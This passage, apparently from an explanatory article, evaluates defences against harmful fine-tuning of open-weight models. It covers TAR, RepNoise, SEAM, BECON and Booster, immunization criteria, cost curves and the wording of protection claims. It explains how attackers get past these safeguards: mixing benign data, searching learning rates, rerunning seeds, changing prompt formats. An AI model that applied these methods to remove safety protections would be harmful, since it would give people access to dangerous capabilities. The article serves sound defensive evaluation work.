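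Similar damage occurs with other defences. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that when TAR keeps an attacked model from relearning hazardous knowledge, the model also does badly on other subjects. They consider this acceptable because it is up to the attacker to preserve the model's abilities. Some of RepNoise's lowest harmfulness scores also came from models that no longer wrote coherent text. At a learning rate of 4e-5, for example, Rosati and colleagues recorded a harmfulness of 0.00 and marked the output as disfluent. This inconveniences an attacker, but trying another learning rate or seed may produce a model that is both harmful and coherent.

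An attacker can also try to protect the model's ability by mixing ordinary examples into the harmful data, an option that the attack in the 72 runs did not use. Suppose both gradients have length 1 and their cosine is c, which a defence like SEAM pushes towards −1. A small step of plain gradient descent on the harmful examples alone changes the two losses by about

harmful loss: −η
ordinary loss: −η × c

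With c = −0.5, the harmful loss falls by η and the ordinary loss rises by half as much. If the attacker instead adds the two gradients together, each loss changes by

−η × (1 + c)

Both losses fall by half of η, so the model becomes more harmful at half the speed while its ordinary ability improves. With c = −0.9, both losses still fall, but at a tenth of the rate at which harmful training alone would lower the harmful loss. Only perfectly opposed gradients would stop this attack. Opposing gradients could therefore be a real obstacle, but against this attacker they are another way of slowing training down.

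The calculation means that a test with harmful data alone would make this kind of defence look stronger than it is. It does not show that SEAM would fail in practice, since real training uses Adam and noisy batches, and the ordinary examples may not cover every ability the attacker cares about. Some work from 2026 bypasses such defences without training the model.

### People who are not trying to remove the protection

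Most people who download an open model don't want to make it harmful. A company might fine-tune one on its own records without noticing a few bad examples in them, and it would probably stop once the model had learned the task. Protection that fails after 50 epochs of purely harmful training may be enough for this company.

There is some evidence for this weaker kind of protection. Rosati and colleagues trained RepNoise models on five harmless tasks that convert text into structured data, then attacked them with 1,000 harmful examples at a learning rate of 3e-5. The harmfulness score was 0.01 or lower on three of the tasks, 0.08 on a fourth and 0.27 on the fifth, which used news texts. Undefended models given the same training scored between 0.55 and 0.75. The news result suggests that harmless fine-tuning can weaken the defence, but the protected models were much safer on all five tasks.

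Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR model on economics texts at a very low learning rate of 2e-6. Its accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its accuracy on the restricted biology questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. Qi and colleagues trained a TAR model at 2e-5 on biology texts that it was supposed to remain able to learn from, and this largely restored the restricted knowledge. A biology department could therefore accidentally undo the safeguard by training on harmless material from its own field at an ordinary learning rate.

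The defence also has drawbacks for these users. In tests by Qi and colleagues, a TAR model solved 4.8% of grade-school maths problems, compared with 74.4% for the original model, and often gave nonsensical answers to questions as simple as what microbiology is. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that the tuned model may perform poorly unless customers keep restricted material out of their training data.

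BECON reduces the model's performance much less. Nguyen and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 76.3% to 71.7% on simple science questions and from 59.0% to 55.3% on a test of common sense, while general knowledge hardly changed. The immunized model learned to sort news slightly better than the original (88.5% against 84.1%) and learned grade-school maths slightly worse (16.0% against 18.2%). A developer who publishes a model might accept these losses to prevent accidental harm, since BECON's harmful score was still only 3.4 after ten epochs of entirely harmful data at a learning rate of 1e-5. But that reasoning applies only to users who train lightly, because someone who chose 1e-4, an ordinary learning rate for LoRA, would lose most of the protection within five epochs on the same data, whether or not they meant to.

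## How to test and state a claim of protection when the attacker chooses the settings

Most of the defences tested so far delay harmful fine-tuning without preventing it. A delay can still be useful, but a claim about it needs to include how long it lasts, what kind of training the defence withstands and how quickly the same training would work on a model without the defence.

### The immunization conditions

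The four conditions for immunization come from *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024). In these conditions, f measures how harmful the model's answers are, g measures how well the model does on ordinary tasks, and the threshold φ is the most harmfulness the defender will accept.

**Resistance** can be strong or weak. A strongly resistant model stays at or below the threshold however long the attacker trains:

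f(model after t steps) ≤ φ, for every t

Weak resistance requires only that t*, the number of training steps needed to cross the threshold, exceed the attack budget. A defense that only delays the attacker therefore counts as weak resistance, and its value depends on that budget.

**Stability** means that g stays about the same after immunization and that the model does not become less safe in other ways. TAR failed the second condition in tests by Qi and colleagues. After TAR training to remove knowledge about biological weapons, the model complied with 32.2% of a general set of harmful requests, up from 22.2%.

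**Generalization** means the defence also works against harmful examples the defender did not have, from the same domain or a different one. The test should also include harmless examples, because Qi and colleagues found that training a RepNoise model on 100 of them largely restored its harmful answers.

**Trainability** means the immunized model learns harmless tasks in about as many steps as the original. The 2024 paper makes this condition optional, because a model that nobody can train still resists attack. But people who want to train such a model for harmless purposes would have a good reason to remove the defence.

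The definition of weak resistance leaves out the training settings, although t* depends heavily on them. In the retraining tests by Rosati and colleagues, an attack on TAR at a learning rate of 1e-6 had not succeeded after 510 steps, while one at 1e-5 took 66. Since the attacker chooses the rate, the figure that matters is the smallest one:

t*min = the minimum of t*(s) over all settings s

No test can try every setting, so the smallest t* that a defender finds may be higher than the true minimum. The 2024 paper recommends a wide search, from learning rates too low to teach the model anything to rates high enough to ruin the model.

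The result also depends on the harmfulness threshold. At a learning rate of 1e-5, BECON's harmful score was 3.4 after 10 epochs and 27.5 after 20. A defender could therefore claim 10 epochs of protection with a threshold of 5, or 20 epochs with a threshold of 30. The 2024 paper has two thresholds. The stricter one is the harmfulness of the original safety-trained model before any attack. The looser one requires only that the defended model be less harmful after an attack than an undefended one, which does not count as a real defence in that paper.

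### What a delay is worth

Qi and colleagues compare claims of protection to security ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert burglar with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A buyer knows what kind of attack the rating covers, even though the safe isn't guaranteed to be burglar-proof. A similar rating for a model would specify the data, training methods, range of settings and number of steps it covers.

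Immunization that only delays an attack is useful if someone can stop the attacker in time, as the provider of a hosted model can. If the fastest known attack takes 5,000 steps and the provider limits each customer to 2,000 steps in total, the delay is enough to prevent that attack. Nobody can enforce such a limit on an attacker who has downloaded the weights. An attacker who succeeds can also publish the harmful model, and others can then use it without doing any training.

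Slowing down harmful training is most useful when there is no attacker. In this case, which Rosati and colleagues call the safety regime, the delay helps prevent accidental misuse and may help a developer show that it acted responsibly. In their security regime, motivated attackers have varying skills and budgets. A delay may stop the weaker ones, who might give up after a few failed runs.

The case against relying on delay is that the defender has to commit first. Zloczower and colleagues point out that the attacker sees the released weights and then decides how long to train. A provider that spends twice as much on immunization cannot respond when the attacker doubles the length of the attack. Zloczower and colleagues also cite older advice from research on adversarial attacks that few realistic attackers can run 100 iterations but not 1,000. If a model could help someone cause a catastrophe,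 a single determined attacker is enough, so this objection seems decisive unless the delay is extremely long.

### The price of extra steps

A delay is easier to judge when converted into money. Zloczower and colleagues, for example, trained a model of about 8 billion parameters for 3,375 steps in their attack, with eight examples per step and up to 512 tokens per example. They do not report GPU-hours, so the training time below is an estimate.

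Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token:

6 × 8 billion parameters × 4,096 tokens ≈ 200 trillion operations per step

An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, can do this in about a second while running well below its rated speed. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a market price of $2.80 per H100-hour for March 2026.

| Steps needed | GPU-hours | Cost |
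|---|---|---|
| 3,375 (no defence) | 0.94 | $2.63 |
| 33,750 (ten times as many) | 9.4 | $26 |
| 337,500 (a hundred times as many) | 94 | $263 |

A defence that made the attacker train ten times as long would add about $24 and eight hours. The attack would still be cheap at other rental prices. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) puts on-demand rates between $2 and $12 an hour, so the tenfold attack would cost roughly $20 to $110. Training all the weights instead of an adapter would need more GPU memory and cost more. The cost also grows roughly in proportion to the model's size, so the same tenfold increase is a greater obstacle with a model of several hundred billion parameters.

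These figures assume that the first run succeeds. An attacker who needed 40 full-length runs to find good settings would pay $105 without a defence and $1,050 with a tenfold delay, plus the cost of testing each model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) makes a similar calculation for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. It considers a budget-conscious attacker who tries each candidate jailbreak on eight samples and pays for a full test only if it looks promising. Someone fine-tuning a model could also abandon bad runs early, so multiplying the number of runs by the price of a full run can overstate the cost.

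Claims stated in dollars also go out of date. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. A provider should therefore state the number of training steps, the batch size and the GPU-hours, along with a dated price.

### Cost curves

A low harmful score after 500 steps could mean the attack has stalled or is about to succeed. To tell the difference, Zloczower and colleagues plot cost curves, which show harmfulness and general ability as training continues. They test often at first and less often later, and plot an undefended model under the same attack for comparison. They change only the length of training and keep the data and objective fixed, so a later rise in harmfulness cannot come from a cleverer attack.

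The horizontal gap between the two harmfulness curves shows how much the defence delays the attack in reaching a given threshold, and the vertical gap shows how much safer the defended model is after a given amount of training. If the vertical gap closes by the end of training, the defence has only delayed the attack.

Early checkpoints from a long attack can make a defense seem to delay an attacker longer than it does. In these runs, the learning rate rises during the first 337 steps and then falls until step 3,375, so the model at step 331 has trained mostly at low rates. An attacker who planned to train for only 331 steps would raise the rate sooner and might do much better. A provider that wants to claim resistance to short attacks has to run them separately, each with its own schedule.

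### The tamper resistance integral

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, reduce a whole attack to one number. At each test point t they multiply safety by capability:

score(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)

Safety is the share of questions about dangerous biology that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral is the area under this score over the attack, evidently divided by the length of the run, since all the published values are below 1. Dahlgren and Muhamed train for 500 steps at a learning rate of 2e-5 and test the model every 100 steps. On the integral, a model that stays safe for 400 steps scores higher than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up equally unsafe.

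Multiplying safety by capability keeps a useless model from scoring well just because it knows nothing dangerous, but it also penalizes a defence for ruining the attacker's model. Suppose an attack leaves one model with safety of 0.35 and capability of 0.60, and another with 0.75 and 0.25. The first scores 0.21 and the second about 0.19, although the attacker would much prefer the first. Defences such as CTRAP and SEAM try to produce the second outcome, so the integral is a poor way to judge them.

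TAR's results show that a single number can be misleading. TAR had the lowest integral of eleven models, 0.145 in the paper's table and 0.161 in its text. Over the run, its safety averaged a high 0.917, but its capability averaged only 0.144. Guessing on four-option questions would give a safety of 0.75 and a capability of about 0.25, so the TAR model did worse than guessing on both kinds of test. It probably often failed to give an answer the software could read, which counts as safe on one test and incapable on the other.

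Small differences in the integral also mean little. A model defended with latent adversarial training scored 0.321, compared with 0.316 for an undefended Llama 3.1. Changing the attack's batch size from 8 to 4 lowered the undefended model's score by about 0.02, four times the gap between the two models.

### Searching for the best attack

A cost curve uses settings that the tester has already chosen. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, instead search for the settings that work best against each model. They run 40 trials for each fine-tuning attack on each model, and a program uses the earlier results to choose the next settings to try. The search covers these values:

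| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 1e-6 to 1e-3 |
| Steps | 16, 64, 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 |
| Schedule | constant or cosine |
| Prompt format | three formats |
| LoRA rank | 8, 16, 32 or 64, with alpha twice the rank |
| Batch size | 16 |

Hossain and colleagues discard any trial that reduces the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than 10%, then report the most harmful model that remains. Without this limit, the model with the highest harmfulness score may be of little use to an attacker. When they removed the limit, one attack on Qwen3-8B reduced the model's accuracy from 59% to 18%.

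Forty trials are far more than most papers on defences run, but they cover only a small part of the range. For a LoRA attack, the table allows 144 combinations even before the choice of learning rate. The program also searches only for harmfulness, and Hossain and colleagues apply the limit on lost ability afterwards, so it may waste trials on settings that ruin the model. A better search might break a defence that this one fails to break.

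The search also leaves out the warm-up length, which Qi and colleagues increased in their attack on TAR after seeing how the defence disrupted the first few steps. A tester who understands a defence can find weaknesses that a standard search misses, so a good evaluation also needs attacks designed for that defence.

Averaging the results of a search can hide the attacks that succeed. In an early version of the TAR paper, 28 attacks counted equally towards the main result, but only two used LoRA, which largely broke the defence. If 26 attacks left accuracy on dangerous questions at 25% and two raised it to 65%, the average would be only 28%. A provider should report the worst result and the settings that produced it, even if it also gives an average.

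Testers should also vary how they ask the questions. An early TAR model scored about 25% on questions about biological weapons in the standard format, which suggested the knowledge was gone. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama's usual chat format and read the full answers, the model scored above 45% without any retraining. TAR's developers later released a version without this problem.

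### Repeated runs and an undefended model

An attacker whose run fails can try again with another seed. If each run succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

An attacker who tries five times against a defence that stops 80% of attacks has about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. Those five tries cost $13 at the price of the undefended run above. Evaluators who repeat a test therefore need to report the worst seed as well as the mean. Five failed attacks are still weak evidence of safety, because they are compatible with a success rate as high as 45% per run at the 95% confidence level.

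The number of steps an attack takes means little without an undefended model for comparison. In tests by Rosati and colleagues, the fastest attack on TAR took 66 steps, nearly seven times as many as the 10 needed for the undefended model. At a learning rate of 1e-5, the undefended model took 20 steps, so the delay was only about threefold. Tests should therefore compare the two models both under the same settings and under the settings that work best against each.

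A comparison at a single learning rate can also be misleading because, as SpecDef showed, two models can give almost identical answers but respond very differently to training. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) examines models whose developers had filtered harmful material out of the pretraining data. These models seemed hard to retrain, but rearranging the weights of an unfiltered model produced the same apparent resistance with little effort, so the missing material may have contributed little or nothing to it. To test whether missing knowledge explains a model's resistance, a researcher can try to produce the same delay in a model that still has the harmful knowledge.

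### Booster under a weak and a strong attack

Hossain and colleagues' tests of Booster show how much the conclusion depends on how the test is designed. Their weakened LoRA attack ran for at most 64 steps on data that was only 2% harmful. At a batch size of 16, the whole run included only about 20 exposures to harmful examples. Booster's original default experiment included 2,000, although at a low learning rate.

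Hossain and colleagues lowered the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B under the weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1, by tuning Booster's own settings. Under the full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 with or without this tuning. Booster would therefore appear very effective in a report based only on the first test and useless in one based only on the second.

Both results are accurate, but they apply to different threats. The full-strength attack resembles one by someone who holds the weights. The weakened attack resembles a small customer upload with a few bad examples, so tuning Booster could be worthwhile for a provider that enforces a limit of 64 steps. The tuning helped much less on Llama-3-8B, where harmfulness after the weakened attack fell only from 0.56 to 0.41, so the provider would need to test its own model before relying on the tuning.

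### Wording the claim

In the abstract of their BECON paper, Nguyen and colleagues report "robust defense against adversarial fine-tuning". That phrase omits the settings, budget and comparison, and BECON's results differ greatly between a service that fixes the training settings and an attacker who has the weights. A useful claim should include enough detail for readers to tell whether it covers a particular attacker.

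When the attacker controls the data only, the provider can state its fixed settings. BECON's results from the service experiment would support this wording:

> "This service trains every job for 20 epochs at a learning rate of 1e-5, with a batch size of 16 and a LoRA adapter of rank 32 and alpha 4. We fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with these settings on 1,000 examples, 80% of them maths problems and 20% harmful. Afterwards, 3.7% of its answers to harmful prompts were harmful, compared with 23.9% for a model with plain safety training. We have not tested other settings or tasks."

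When customers also choose the settings, the claim has to cover everything the service accepts, including the highest learning rate combined with the longest run. The figures in this example are invented:

> "Customers can choose a learning rate up to 5e-5 and train for up to 2,000 steps in total, counting any further training of a tuned model. They cannot change the adapter or batch size, or download the weights. We searched this range with three kinds of harmful data, tested the most extreme combinations, and repeated the strongest attacks with five seeds. The worst model that kept at least 90% of its general ability gave harmful answers to 6% of harmful prompts. The same search on an undefended model reached 58%."

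An attacker with the weights has no enforced limits, so the claim should describe a measured delay and include the attack that ended it. For BECON, it could read:

> "We trained LoRA adapters for Llama-2-7B on harmful examples only. At a learning rate of 1e-5, harmful answers made up 3.4% of responses to harmful prompts after 10 epochs and 50.2% after 50. At 1e-4, they made up 47.9% after five epochs. We did not run the same attacks on an undefended model, so we cannot say how much the defence slowed them. The defence can reduce harm from light or accidental training, but it does not stop an attacker who trains for longer or at a higher rate."
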